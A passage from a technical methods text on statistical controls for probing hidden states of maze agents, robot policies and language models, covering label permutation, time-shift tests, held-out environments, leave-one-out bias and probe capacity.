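The test that worked compared each neuron's relation to the action values from its own session with its relation to those from other sessions. Random-walk neurons passed at the chance rate. The test also detected fewer genuine action-value neurons than ordinary regression did, 29% compared with 42%. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied it to earlier recordings of 214 neurons from rats' basal ganglia, the group of structures that includes the striatum. The share of apparent action-value neurons dropped from 32% to 3.6%.

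In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats. They accepted that the ordinary test produces false positives. In their simulations, it identified just over 10% of unrelated neurons as significant, where 5% would be expected. But they still found action-value signals with stricter tests. Three of these tests gave significant results in seven of eight brain regions, and even the comparison across sessions gave significant results in several, including parts of the striatum.

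They also argued that comparing sessions can be too strict. In their experiments, the better option changed sides at the start of every block, and blocks were about 40 trials long in every session. Action values from different sessions therefore often rose and fell together, or one rose as the other fell. A neuron that tracks action values will then also correlate with values from the wrong session, which raises the threshold that its correlation with the right session's values must exceed. This makes the test more likely to miss a real signal but does not create false ones.

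Part of the disagreement is about how neurons drift. Shin and colleagues found that including a neuron's activity on the previous three trials in the regression reduced false positives to the chance rate. A similar correction had failed in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's tests. Shin and colleagues simulated mild, steady fluctuations matched to their recordings, whereas Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein used a random walk, which can drift without limit. Shin and colleagues advise researchers to measure any method's error rates on null data that resemble their own. This is easy with a simulated controller, because pairing hidden states from one run with labels from an unrelated run produces a realistic null data set.

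Harris (2020) tested a method closer to probing in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*. He simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and used linear regression on all ten to predict an unrelated behavioural variable. An ordinary significance test gave a false positive in each of 1,000 simulations. Scoring on held-out data did not solve the problem. When he chose the test trials at random, the regression beat a prediction made without the neurons in every simulation. With contiguous blocks of test trials, it still did so in 54% of simulations when the variable switched between two values, and in 92% when it drifted continuously. Training only on earlier trials and testing on later ones reduced these figures to 1% and 61%. A drift that happens to match the variable in one part of a recording often continues to match it in the next, so splitting a single long episode into training and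 test segments is not safe either.

### Moving whole episodes

The remedy for the T-maze is to permute the 200 episode labels and give every step its episode's new label. This preserves the runs of identical labels, and under the null hypothesis each arrangement is as likely as the real one. The shuffle also exposes a train-test split that puts steps from the same episode in both sets. A probe that scores 100% by recognising episodes will do so under any assignment of labels to episodes, so its shuffled scores will also be near 100%.

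Episodes from different mazes may not all be exchangeable. Suppose the goal is on the left in most episodes of maze 3 and on the right in most episodes of maze 7. Shuffling labels across mazes destroys that pattern, so a probe that only identifies the maze will beat the baseline. Permuting episode labels within each maze preserves the pattern, so probes trained on the shuffled labels can use it too. This requires labels that vary within a maze. The real-world scenes in *Encoded but Not in Control* meet the same requirement because each has several possible target objects.

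Labels that change during an episode, such as whether the goal is left of the agent's heading, need a different scheme. The researcher keeps each episode's label sequence whole and pairs it with the hidden states of another episode, as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did with sessions. If the episodes differ in length, she can cut both to the shorter length or swap only between episodes of similar length. Harris found that this method gave a correct false-positive rate in his simulations. He asks for at least five recordings, which have 120 possible orderings. Four recordings have only 24, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/24$, or 0.042, and the real pairing reaches it only by scoring higher than all the others.

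The episodes must be independent runs under the same conditions, and even then a common cause can produce a positive result. Harris gives the example of recording quality and the animal's performance both declining over a series of sessions. In a controller study, a large maze might produce both long distances from the goal and unusual hidden states. A probe for distance could then do better with the true pairing than with swapped ones just by detecting large mazes. Swapping only between episodes in the same maze rules out this explanation.

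When the simulator generates the label by a known random rule, the researcher can do better than shuffling by drawing new labels from that rule. For example, if the goal jumps between two arms at random times, she can generate new schedules of jumps, refit the probe to each and compare the scores with the one from the real schedule. Harris calls these artificial schedules pseudosessions and ranks the method as the most reliable of those he tested. It works with a single recording and requires no assumption about how the hidden state drifts. However, the agent must have no influence on the label, which rules out labels defined relative to its heading. Shin and colleagues extended the method by simulating each rat's choices from a fitted learning model, so the reliability of their version depends on how well that model describes the rat's behavior.

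### Shifting labels in time

With one long episode and no known rule for the label, a researcher can shift the label sequence in time relative to the hidden states. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes the intuition with two neurons. If they fire together only by chance, they should do so about as often after one neuron's activity is shifted in time. In a circular shift, labels pushed past the end of the episode reappear at the beginning, which preserves how often each label occurs and nearly all the runs of identical labels.

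*fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026) stresses that the test is valid only if, under the null hypothesis, every rotation of the sequence was as likely as the original. With $L$ steps there are $L$ rotations, so the smallest possible p-value is $1/L$. Rotations of a controller episode are rarely equally likely, because the memory is blank at reset, the distance to the goal tends to shrink, and the run may end when the agent arrives. Rotating such a sequence puts the end of the episode next to its beginning and creates a jump that the real data never contain. In Harris's simulations, these jumps made the shifted series worse predictors, so the unshifted one looked better than it should have.

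Small rotations are also a problem because a slow signal stays partly aligned with itself after a small shift, as *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) notes. The resulting null distribution was broad and had a nonzero mean. Short recordings had too few well-separated shifts for independent comparisons. The method is useless for a label that never changes within an episode, because every rotation reproduces the original labels and $p = 1$.

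A linear shift avoids the artificial jump because it does not wrap the series around. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) describes a version that pairs the middle segment of one series with segments of the other that start up to $N$ steps earlier or later. With $N = 19$, there are 38 shifted pairings, and a result is significant at the 5% level only if the true pairing beats all of them. This strict rule keeps the false positive rate at or below 5% when the two series are independent and the shifted one is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not depend on when the recording starts. In Harris's simulations, the test gave false positives in under 3% of cases. It detected every real relation with the switching variable and 89% of those with the drifting one.

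A legged robot that has been walking for some time over uniform terrain might satisfy stationarity, but a maze agent heading for a goal would not. The shifts also have to be long enough for the hidden state to change substantially. At 50 decisions a second, 19 steps last less than 0.4 seconds, and a hidden state that changes little in that time will predict the shifted labels almost as well as the original ones. A larger $N$ makes the test more likely to detect a relation, but uses up more of the episode.

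### Shuffling within a time step

Elapsed time is a common nuisance variable. If the goal is usually in view late in an episode and seldom early, a probe can predict "goal in view" from any trace of elapsed time in the hidden state. To include this effect in the baseline, the researcher shuffles labels only among states recorded at the same step. Labels from step 30, for example, stay at step 30 but move between episodes. This preserves the label's frequency at each step, so a probe that uses only elapsed time does as well on shuffled labels as on real ones.

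Drawing a new permutation for each step, however, breaks up the runs within episodes and makes the null too narrow again. The solution is to draw one permutation of the episodes and use it at every step. This pairs each episode's hidden states with another episode's labels, aligned from reset, and preserves both the runs and the effect of elapsed time. It also changes how to interpret Shin and colleagues' objection. When all episodes share a timetable, the comparison is strict because a probe can't beat the baseline just by following the timetable. This is desirable when the timetable is a nuisance, but not when it is part of the signal under study.

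A language-model study by Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, shows how much position can contribute. They had LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve problems by writing out their reasoning. They took the hidden state at each word or word fragment of the reasoning and inserted it into a second run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labeled each state by whether the second run gave the right answer, and trained linear probes to predict this label on 25 tasks. They kept all the states from one question in the same fold because those states are strongly correlated.

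States from early in the reasoning produced the right answer more often than later ones, so a probe might do well by detecting only a state's position. Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. The origin control gives every state at the same position one fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by identifying the position. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, so a probe can learn only how often the label is positive there.

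| Mean AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The origin control shows that the probes could partly recover position from the hidden state. The within-position control shows that this would have raised their scores on the real task only 0.03 to 0.05 above the chance level of 0.5. Most of the real score must therefore come from differences between states at the same position. The result is less clear for questions about causal judgement, where Qwen's probe scored 0.524, which is 0.042 above the within-position control but 0.021 below the origin control. Both differences are smaller than the standard deviation of its score across folds, 0.053, so neither means much.

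These controls measure the size of the position effect, not its statistical significance. As described, the within-position shuffle permutes labels at each position separately, so repeating it many times would not give a valid null distribution for correlated states. The control probes also reuse the regularisation strength chosen for the real labels, so they may have scored slightly lower than they would have with retuning.

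### When the label is fixed for each environment

If the goal is always in the left half of some mazes and the right half of others, all episodes in the same maze have the same label. The researcher can then permute labels only between whole mazes, so a study with few mazes has few possible arrangements.

With eight mazes, four of each kind, there are $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ ways to assign the labels. A researcher can test all 70 instead of sampling at random, and the p-value is the share of assignments, including the real one, that score at least as high as the real one. One of the other 69 always ties with the real one, because swapping every "left" with every "right" reverses the probe's weights and the probe gets the same mazes right. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. With six mazes, three of each kind, it is 2/20, or 0.10, so even a perfect probe cannot reach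 0.05.

| Mazes (left, right) | Arrangements | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 (3, 3) | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 6 (2, 4) | 15 | 1/15 = 0.067 |
| 7 (3, 4) | 35 | 1/35 = 0.029 |
| 8 (4, 4) | 70 | 2/70 = 0.029 |
| 10 (5, 5) | 252 | 2/252 = 0.008 |

With an unequal split, swapping every maze's label would change the number of mazes of each kind, so that swap is not among the arrangements and causes no tie. Seven mazes therefore work as well as eight.

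Recording more episodes does not change these limits. Ten thousand episodes in eight mazes still allow only 70 arrangements of the labels, although a single-step shuffle of the same data could give $p = 0.001$ after 999 shuffles. Eight mazes are also too few for testing more than one property. With two, the usual Bonferroni correction requires a p-value of 0.025 or less for each, which eight mazes cannot produce. If the simulator can generate mazes, she can solve the problem by making more. Otherwise, she can redesign the task so that the goal's side varies within each maze.

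Mehrafarin and Konstas had enough units for this kind of test. They applied the probe from each of 25 tasks to every other task, which gave 600 scores per model. On LLaMA, the mean AUROC was 0.71 when the two tasks required the same type of reasoning and 0.65 when they required different types. Because each task contributes to many of the 600 scores, they shuffled the reasoning types among the 25 tasks rather than among the scores. None of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

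## Testing the probe in environments it has not seen

Permuting labels estimates the score a probing procedure would get by chance on a given train-test split, but it doesn't show whether the split is demanding enough. A probe trained on states from one maze may do well in that maze for reasons that don't carry over to any other. Testing the probe in mazes that supplied none of its training data checks this directly.

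### Four ways to split the data

Suppose the goal is always in the left half of four mazes and always in the right half of four others, and the researcher records 25 episodes in each. Suppose also that the agent's hidden state identifies the maze, perhaps through the colour of the walls, but contains nothing about goals. A linear probe with 256 weights can learn to output "left" for four clusters of hidden states and "right" for the other four. It scores 100% whether she picks test steps at random or holds out whole episodes, because every maze supplies both training and test data, but in a new maze its predictions would be no better than chance.

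Shuffling labels among steps or episodes does not expose this, because it breaks the link between maze and label, and the shuffled scores fall to about 50%. Permuting the labels of whole mazes does, because the probe then scores 100% on every shuffle, which gives $p = 1$. But a hidden state that represented the goal perfectly would also give $p = 1$, so she has to change the split to distinguish the two cases.

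The possible splits form a ladder, and each step up closes a shortcut.

| Split | What training and test data never share | Shortcut that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random steps | A step | Matching a test step to its neighbours in the same episode |
| Whole episodes | An episode | Recognising the maze |
| Whole environments | A maze | Cues that one maze generator puts in all its mazes |
| Whole families of environments | A maze generator, simulator or benchmark | Cues common to all families, such as elapsed time |

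Some probes cannot be tested on held-out tasks or scenes because the task or scene is the label. *PAIR* (2026), a study of a vision-language-action model, uses a probe to predict which of ten tasks a frame comes from, and keeps all frames of a trajectory in the same fold. It could not hold out whole tasks, because a probe cannot predict a label that was missing from its training data. The same limit applies to a probe for scene identity, which *Encoded but Not in Control* trains alongside its probe for the object named in the instruction. The object probe is easier to test strictly because its label depends on the current instruction. When "ketchup" becomes "milk" in an unchanged scene, the label changes too, so the probe cannot predict it by recognising the scene alone.

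*MVP-LAM* (2026) measures how well a linear probe recovers a robot's real actions from "latent actions", a model's summary of the robot's movements. It evaluates this on Bridge V2, a collection of robot demonstrations, and on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks that the paper counts as out of distribution.

Even the strictest split between training and test environments does not control for a nuisance variable that works the same way in all of them. Elapsed time is one such variable, so the researcher still needs to control for it separately.

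### New to the probe or new to the controller

A maze can be new to the probe even if the controller trained in it. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) fits probes on clips in which the target object is near its average position for the task, then tests them on clips in which the object is further away. The encoder had trained on both sorts of position, so the paper describes this as a test of the probe's transfer, not of how the encoder handles unfamiliar data.

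Most tests on "unseen tasks" in robotics are of this type. Bhardwaj and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on ten tasks, then used three tasks to train their failure monitors and three others to test them. *SAFE* (2025), which trains a failure detector on the internal features of several robot policies, holds out three of ten LIBERO tasks. Its LIBERO policies had already been fine-tuned on that benchmark, so the held-out tasks were new to the detector but probably familiar to the policies.

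If the controller was trained in the maze but the probe was not, a high score shows that one readout works across mazes, which suggests that the hidden state represents the property in the same way in each. If neither was trained in the maze, a high score also shows that the controller forms this representation outside its training mazes, which is the more interesting result for a navigator meant for unfamiliar houses. But a low score is then harder to interpret, because the controller itself may navigate poorly in the new mazes. Its success rate there can help show whether this is the problem, as can a new probe fitted on some episodes from those mazes and tested on others.

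A researcher who trains her own controller can avoid much of this ambiguity by reserving some mazes before training starts. She then runs the same held-out test twice, once on mazes the controller trained on and once on the reserved ones. If she downloads a robot policy instead, she may not know which environments were in its training data, in which case she can only claim that the test environments were new to the probe.

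### Leaving out one environment at a time

With only eight mazes, setting several aside permanently would waste scarce data. Leave-one-environment-out cross-validation uses each maze for testing once.

1. The researcher removes all 25 episodes of one maze.
2. She chooses the regularisation strength, the layer and any other settings using only the remaining seven mazes. For each candidate setting, she trains on six of them and validates on the seventh, rotating until each has served for validation.
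3. She refits the probe on all seven mazes with the best setting. The scaling of the hidden units also comes from these seven alone.
4. She scores the probe once on the maze she removed.
5. She repeats the whole process for the other seven mazes and reports all eight scores as well as their average.

With ten candidate settings, each maze requires $7 \times 10 + 1 = 71$ fits, so the full procedure requires 568 fits. Repeating it for all 70 possible assignments of labels to mazes takes 39,760 fits, which is feasible for a linear probe on a few hundred units but not for a large network.

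The inner rotation matters because the settings that work best on familiar mazes may not work best on new ones. If she tuned on a random split of the seven training mazes, she would favour weak regularisation whenever it helped the probe to memorise those mazes. Tuning on the removed maze would be worse, because the labels meant for testing the probe would then influence it. *SAFE* tunes its detectors on separate runs of the training tasks and uses the held-out tasks only for the final test. This prevents the held-out tasks from influencing the detectors, but it may not select the settings that transfer best.

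Preprocessing can leak information too. *PAIR* reduces large representations to 50 principal components, the directions in which the data vary most, and computes the components and the scaling from the training part of each fold. Computing them from all eight mazes would let the held-out maze's features influence which directions the probe could use.

### Why chance can be 0%

Leaving out one of 20 balanced episodes can lower the chance level to 0%, and leaving out one maze does the same when each maze has a single label. Removing a "left" maze leaves three "left" mazes and four "right" ones for training, so a probe that always predicts the more common training label predicts "right" and is wrong at every step in the held-out maze. The reverse happens when a "right" maze is removed.

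The effect is stronger with eight mazes than with 20 episodes. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, give the general rule. If $N$ units have labels 0 or 1 with mean $\mu$, removing unit $j$ changes the mean of the training labels to

$$\mu_{-j} = \frac{\mu N - y_j}{N - 1}.$$

The training mean is $1/(N-1)$ lower when the removed label is 1 than when it is 0. The difference is about 5 percentage points for 20 episodes and 14 for eight mazes. In the eight-maze case, "left" mazes make up 43% of the training data when a "left" maze is removed and 57% when a "right" maze is removed. Recording more steps in each maze does not change these shares.

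AUROC has the same problem. A held-out maze with only one label has no positive-negative pairs to compare, so the researcher has to pool outputs across folds. If the probe outputs little more than the training mean, "left" mazes get about 0.43 and "right" mazes about 0.57. Every pair is then in the wrong order, so the pooled AUROC is 0.

Real probes are rarely this extreme, but their predictions tend towards the training mean, especially under strong regularisation. Austin and colleagues applied leave-one-out cross-validation to randomly generated features and labels, for which a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5. Regularised logistic regression, the model behind many linear probes, averaged 0.23. Random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier, whose predictions tend less strongly towards the mean, both averaged 0.48.

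The bias also distorts tuning, because strong regularisation pulls predictions towards the training mean and leave-one-out testing penalises such predictions. The procedure therefore tends to select weaker regularisation than it should. In the maze study, both the inner and outer rotations have this bias.

Austin and colleagues propose removing a random example of the opposite class from the training data each time an example is held out. In the maze study, holding out a "left" maze would mean also dropping a random "right" maze from training, leaving three of each. This removes a seventh of the training data. Rebalancing this way restored the average AUROC on random data to about 0.5. On 49 public datasets, it raised the median AUROC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of these datasets had an AUROC of exactly 0 under ordinary leave-one-out, but none was below 0.4 after rebalancing.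 Alternatively, the researcher can hold out one "left" and one "right" maze together, which also leaves three of each and gives 16 possible test pairs.

Whichever version she uses, the shuffled-label baseline has to use the same split, rebalancing and tuning as the real probe. Permuting the eight maze labels keeps four of each, so every shuffled run has the same problem as the real run. Suppose the shuffled scores average 30% and the real score is 50%. The real score is no better than a coin flip, but it is above the baseline, so the probe may have found something. If she instead permuted whole-maze labels but split the steps at random, the probe could recognise the mazes again and the shuffled scores would be near 100%.

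None of this arises if each maze contains both labels in similar proportions, because removing a maze then hardly changes the class balance.

### Predicting success on new robot tasks

Zhang and colleagues show how much the split can change a result. Their main data come from LIBERO-Goal, a group of ten LIBERO tasks. Their label combines eventual success with the time remaining. In a successful trajectory of length $T$, step $t$ has the value

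$$v_t = 0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

which is 1 at the last step, 0.61 at 50 steps before it and 0.37 at 100 steps before it. Every step of a failed trajectory has the value 0.

The probes are regularised linear models, with the regularisation strength chosen by cross-validation. The "demo split" keeps related trajectories together but draws training and test trajectories from the same tasks. The "task split" tests the probes on tasks that supplied no training data. The study also includes smaller checks on CALVIN-D and RobotWin, two other robot-manipulation benchmarks.

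| Benchmark and features | $R^2$, familiar tasks | $R^2$, new tasks | Rank correlation, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.74 | 0.55 | – |
| CALVIN-D, OpenVLA | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| RobotWin, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.87 | −0.85 | 0.11 |

The RobotWin probe has the best score of the three on familiar tasks but by far the worst on new ones. The CALVIN-D comparison is less exact than the others because its two scores come from different layers of OpenVLA, an openly available robot policy.

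The modest drop on LIBERO-Goal may be partly due to the similarity of its tasks. They reuse a few objects, such as a bowl, a plate, a stove, a wine bottle and a cabinet, so a held-out task is not a very new environment. The random-projection baseline also fell, from 0.56 on familiar tasks to 0.39 on new ones, so the advantage of $\pi_{0.5}$ over it barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.16. General-purpose image encoders did nearly as well as the robot policies: DINOv2 fell from 0.69 to 0.51 and CLIP from 0.67 to 0.51. The exception among the robot policies was $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$, which scored only 0.30 on familiar tasks and 0.07 on new ones, below the 0.11 for a probe given only the robot's readings of its own body.

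A negative $R^2$ as large as the one on RobotWin looks like evidence of systematic error, but a probe can reach it with predictions that are merely unrelated to the labels. Let $r$ be the correlation between predictions and labels, $k$ the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the labels, and $d$ the difference between their means in units of the labels' standard deviation. Expanding the squared error gives

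$$R^2 = 2rk - k^2 - d^2.$$

If the predictions vary as much as the labels ($k = 1$), have the right mean ($d = 0$) and correlate with them at only 0.11, then $R^2 = 0.22 - 1 = -0.78$. This is close to the reported −0.85, but the comparison is approximate because the reported correlation is between ranks. The probe learned to make widely varying predictions on familiar tasks and kept making them on unfamiliar tasks, where they barely correlated with the labels.

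By the same formula, rescaling with the best possible $k$ and $d$ gives $R^2 = r^2$. On CALVIN-D, that would raise $R^2$ from 0.04 to about 0.12, still far below the score on familiar tasks. On RobotWin, it would be about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious and treat these benchmarks as evidence that success is decodable within a set of tasks, not that their probes transfer reliably between tasks.

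Their comparison matched states by task and time step and used only pairs whose labels differed by at least 0.20. The main $\pi_{0.5}$ probe ordered 94.22% of 4,605 pairs correctly. Across ten runs with different layers and random seeds, the figure ranged from 89.58% to 94.22%.

The corresponding "label-shuffle" score of 50.05% adds little. The methods section describes a swap made during scoring, which gives any probe an average score of 50%. The paper's abstract and tables call this a label-shuffled control, which could suggest a probe refitted to shuffled labels. The 94.22% score is convincing without the control, because guessing would almost never score that high even if the overlapping pairs carried only as much information as 100 independent pairs.

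Matching rules out the explanation that the probe reads elapsed time or a task label, but it does not test transfer to new tasks. The matched pairs come from three LIBERO-Goal tasks, which may also appear in the probe's training data. The task split tests whether the readout works on tasks the probe was not trained on, and a probe could pass either test and fail the other.

### A failure monitor with repeated starting positions

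In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) ran OpenVLA on five LIBERO tasks, 20 times each, and then repeated the runs with a black rectangle covering part of the camera image. The rectangle reduced the success rate from 57% to 17%.

A logistic probe trained on activations from the occluded runs to recognise steps shortly before a failure had an AUROC of 0.972 on failed occluded episodes, at the best of the three layers tried. Without refitting, the same probe had an AUROC of 0.689 on episodes in which the camera image was shifted instead. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures in 100 episodes, so there were no positive examples from which to compute an AUROC.

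The figure of 0.972 is hard to interpret because the fitting and evaluation data came from the same tasks, random seed and starting states. Mahato and Ren point out that splitting by episode cannot solve this if another run recreates the same episode. In a deterministic simulator, two episodes logged under different numbers can start identically and stay similar for many steps. Researchers who want independent episodes also have to split the data by starting state or seed.

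The camera-shift result is more informative, since a probe that had only learned to detect a black rectangle would fail on it. However, the tasks and starting states remained the same, so this is still not a test in a new environment. Elapsed time may also contribute to both scores. When no specific error triggers the failure label, the label marks the steps before the time limit, and a probe could recognise those steps just by detecting that the episode has run for a long time.

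A simpler monitor's AUROC fell much less, from 0.654 under occlusion to 0.635 under the camera shift. To build it, Mahato and Ren took the difference between the average activation in failed episodes and the average in successful ones, then scored each step by how far its activation lay in that direction. The logistic probe's AUROC was 0.32 higher than the simpler monitor's under occlusion, the condition the probe was fitted to, but only 0.05 higher under the camera shift, so most of what the probe gained from fitting individual steps did not transfer.

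Mahato and Ren list requirements for a proper test, including separate starting states, several seeds, separate tests for new tasks and new disturbances, and confidence intervals computed by resampling whole episodes.

### Holding out an object layout

ETHRC's *GR00T N1.6*, a report from a robotics club, applies leave-one-environment-out testing to a version of NVIDIA's GR00T robot policy. The simulated robot faces a bottle, a cola can and an orange in a row, and has to pick up whichever one the instruction names. The three objects can be arranged in six orders, and each order is one environment. ETHRC trained a linear probe on five of the orders, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each order had been held out once.

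The probe reads the vector that the vision-language part of the network passes to the part that generates movements. It identified the target object with 99.8% accuracy and the target's position (left, middle or right) with 96.4%, compared with about 33% for uniform guessing. Every order includes all three targets, so removing an order does not leave any class underrepresented. No object always stands in the same place, so an object's identity does not reveal its position.

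The test is a little less strict than it seems, because each object occupies each position in exactly two of the six orders. When ETHRC held out the order orange–can–bottle, for example, the training data still included can–orange–bottle, which also has the bottle on the right. The held-out order therefore contained no new combination of target and position, only a new arrangement of the other two objects. The probe could have learned nine separate combinations of object and position instead of a general code for "right". To test for a general code, ETHRC could hold out both orders with the bottle on the right and check whether the probe still predicts the bottle's position correctly.

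The probe could also score highly by identifying the object from the instruction alone, since the instruction names the target. All the episodes were successful, so the arm moved towards the target, and the probe might infer the target's position from the arm. ETHRC proposes changing the instruction while keeping the robot's state the same, which would distinguish between these possibilities.

The amount of data is also uncertain. ETHRC describes 376 sampled steps from 18 successful sequences, which would be one for each combination of order and target, but its table of episodes adds up to 94. It also gives no shuffled-label baseline. A score of 96% is unlikely to be luck with either number of episodes, but 45% would have been hard to judge.

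### Why a score drops

A probe can lose accuracy in a new maze for three reasons. The probe may have relied on a shortcut that works only in the old mazes. The controller may represent the property differently in the new maze. Or the representation may be the same, but the range or frequency of the labels may have changed.

A probe can rely on shortcuts even when the label varies within each maze. Suppose the label is "the goal is left of the agent's heading" and the goal never moves within a maze. In each training maze, the agent's position and heading determine the label. Even if the hidden state contains only those two things, a probe with enough training data may learn which combinations of them go with "left" in each maze. In a new maze those combinations are wrong, and the probe's score falls to chance. To check for this shortcut, the researcher can fit a second probe to the maze's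 identity and the agent's true position and heading, without the hidden state. If it matches the original probe's score on familiar mazes, that score can be explained without supposing that the hidden state contains any further information about the goal.

A code that differs between mazes can produce the same drop. Suppose a hidden unit is positive when the goal is on the left in some mazes, but negative when the goal is on the left in others. A probe trained on mazes of one type gets every answer wrong in mazes of the other type. An AUROC far below 0.5 suggests such a reversal, once unequal classes have been ruled out as the cause. More complicated differences give scores near chance. A fresh probe trained in the new maze and tested on separate episodes will recover the property if the information is there. However, it may also learn a shortcut specific to that maze, so its success does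 not prove that the controller has a separate code for the goal.

A change in the labels can greatly reduce $R^2$ even when the probe puts every state in the right order. Suppose the hidden state encodes the distance to the goal as a fraction of the maze's width. A probe trained in mazes 10 metres wide will then predict half the true distance in a maze 20 metres wide. If the distances in the wider maze are spread evenly from 0 to 20 metres, the rank correlation is 1 but $R^2$ is 0, the same as for a probe that always predicts the average distance in that maze. For a yes-or-no label, a change in how often the answer is "yes" can put the probe's cut-off in the wrong place, which reduces accuracy but not AUROC.

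Zhang and colleagues' results narrow down some of these explanations. On LIBERO-Goal, a probe given only the task's identity had an $R^2$ of about zero on familiar tasks. Such a probe predicts each task's average label, so the averages must have been nearly equal. Differences in average label between tasks therefore cannot explain the fall from 0.74 to 0.55. On RobotWin, the rank correlation was also very low, so a single change of scale for all the new tasks cannot fully explain the failure. A different change of scale for each task still could, because it can scramble the order of states pooled from several tasks. Rank correlations computed within each task would show whether it does.

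The type of probe also affects the size of the drop. Bhardwaj and colleagues compared several failure monitors on $\pi_{0.5}$, using all 20 ways to split six simulated tasks into three for training and three for testing. Two of the monitors used the same activations. One, from *SAFE*, learns from labelled successes and failures. Its AUROC over whole episodes was 0.930 when it trained on all six tasks and 0.896 on unseen tasks. The other, logpZO, learns what activations look like in successful runs and flags departures from them. Its AUROC fell from 0.904 to 0.634. A new task produces unusual activations whether or not the robot is failing, which is a likely reason for the larger drop. Part of each drop may also come from training on three tasks instead of six.

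*SAFE* found the same contrast with other robot policies. On SimplerEnv, another simulated benchmark, its detector fell from 0.895 on familiar tasks to 0.848 on new ones, while a detector that measures distance from known activations fell from 0.884 to 0.528. Averaged over four combinations of policy and benchmark, *SAFE*'s detector fell only from 0.814 to 0.780, and for OpenVLA its score rose slightly. The score can rise because some tasks are easier than others and the average covers only three random choices of held-out tasks. A large drop with one probe is weak evidence that a representation shares nothing across tasks, because another probe on the same activations may transfer well.

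### Whether the test is too strict

One objection to held-out tests is that a probe could fail them even if the controller represents the property in every maze. The direction in the network's hidden state that encodes "left" may differ from maze to maze. If the controller first identifies the maze and then decodes the rest of its memory accordingly, a simple probe fitted in other mazes will miss information that the controller can use. Failure on new mazes would then reflect the format of the representation and would not show whether the information is present.

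The train-test split should match the claim. A score on new episodes in familiar mazes supports the claim that the property is decodable in those mazes, provided that other controls have excluded shortcuts. The claim that the agent has a general representation of the goal's direction has to be tested in new mazes, because "general" means that the same readout works in all of them. Reporting both scores shows readers how much the result depends on familiarity. With few training mazes, the researcher can also plot the held-out score against the number of mazes used for fitting. If the score is still rising when all the training mazes are used, the probe may have seen too little variety.

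Rank correlation or AUROC, computed within each new maze and then averaged, shows whether the probe orders states correctly despite a change in scale. The researcher can also recalibrate the probe by labelling a few episodes from the new maze, fitting $a$ and $b$ in $y \approx a + b\hat{y}$ to them, and testing the adjusted predictions on the maze's other episodes. In the 20-metre maze example, $b = 2$ raises $R^2$ from 0 to 1. Two numbers are too few to encode a map of the maze, so a large improvement is good evidence that the original readout carried over. She should give the shuffled probes the same recalibration and report how many labelled episodes she used. She should also report the sign of $b$, since a negative value means that the original predictions tended to fall as the true values rose.

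Recalibration is less helpful for a failure monitor that has to work the first time a robot attempts a task, because there are no labelled failures to adjust it with. The relevant score is then the one without adjustment, and even a good AUROC may not be enough. Mahato and Ren set their monitor's alarm threshold using undisturbed runs, yet on those same runs the probe with an AUROC of 0.972 under occlusion raised an average of 3.32 alarms per episode.

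## Probe families of different capacity

Two probes trained on the same hidden states can give opposite results if they differ in capacity, meaning how complex a mapping from representation to label each can fit. Suppose the maze agent's memory contains two units, $a$ and $b$. Unit $a$ is +1 when the agent faces north and −1 when it faces south. Unit $b$ is +1 when the goal is to the west and −1 when it is to the east. The goal is on the agent's left if it faces north with the goal to the west, or south with the goal to the east, so the label is "left" exactly when $ab = 1$. If all four combinations are equally common, a logistic probe on $a$ and $b$ learns weights of zero and gets 50% accuracy, while a small neural network can learn the product and get 100%.

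### From a single unit to a large network

The table lists common probes in rough order of capacity, for a representation of 512 units and a yes-or-no label.

| Family | What the probe computes | Fitted numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Single unit | A cut-off on one unit | 2, plus the choice of unit |
| Sparse linear | A weighted sum of, say, ten units | 11, plus the choice of units |
| Ridge or logistic | A weighted sum of all units | 513 |
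| Small MLP | One hidden layer of 10 units | 5,141 |
| Large MLP | Two hidden layers of 1,000 units each | 1,515,001 |
| Kernel | Weighted similarities to the training states | One per training state, plus an offset |

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a simple neural network. With one hidden layer it computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\big(w_2^\top g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2\big),$$

where $g$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Without $g$, the two layers would reduce to a single weighted sum. Two hidden units are enough for the compass example, because $g(a+b) + g(-a-b)$ is 2 when the signs of $a$ and $b$ agree and 0 when they differ.

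Single-unit and sparse probes test a narrower claim, that the network concentrates the property in one unit or a few. There are about $3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick ten units out of 512, so searching for the best ten adds capacity that the count of 11 parameters leaves out. At the other end of the capacity range, a kernel probe with a narrow similarity function mostly copies the labels of the nearest training states. It therefore benefits most from a split that puts neighbouring steps of an episode in both the training and test sets.

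Even a linear probe can memorise a small data set, as the T-maze example showed. A linear probe on 512 units can fit any labelling of up to 513 training states, provided that the 513 do not all lie in one hyperplane.

### Regularisation and training-set size

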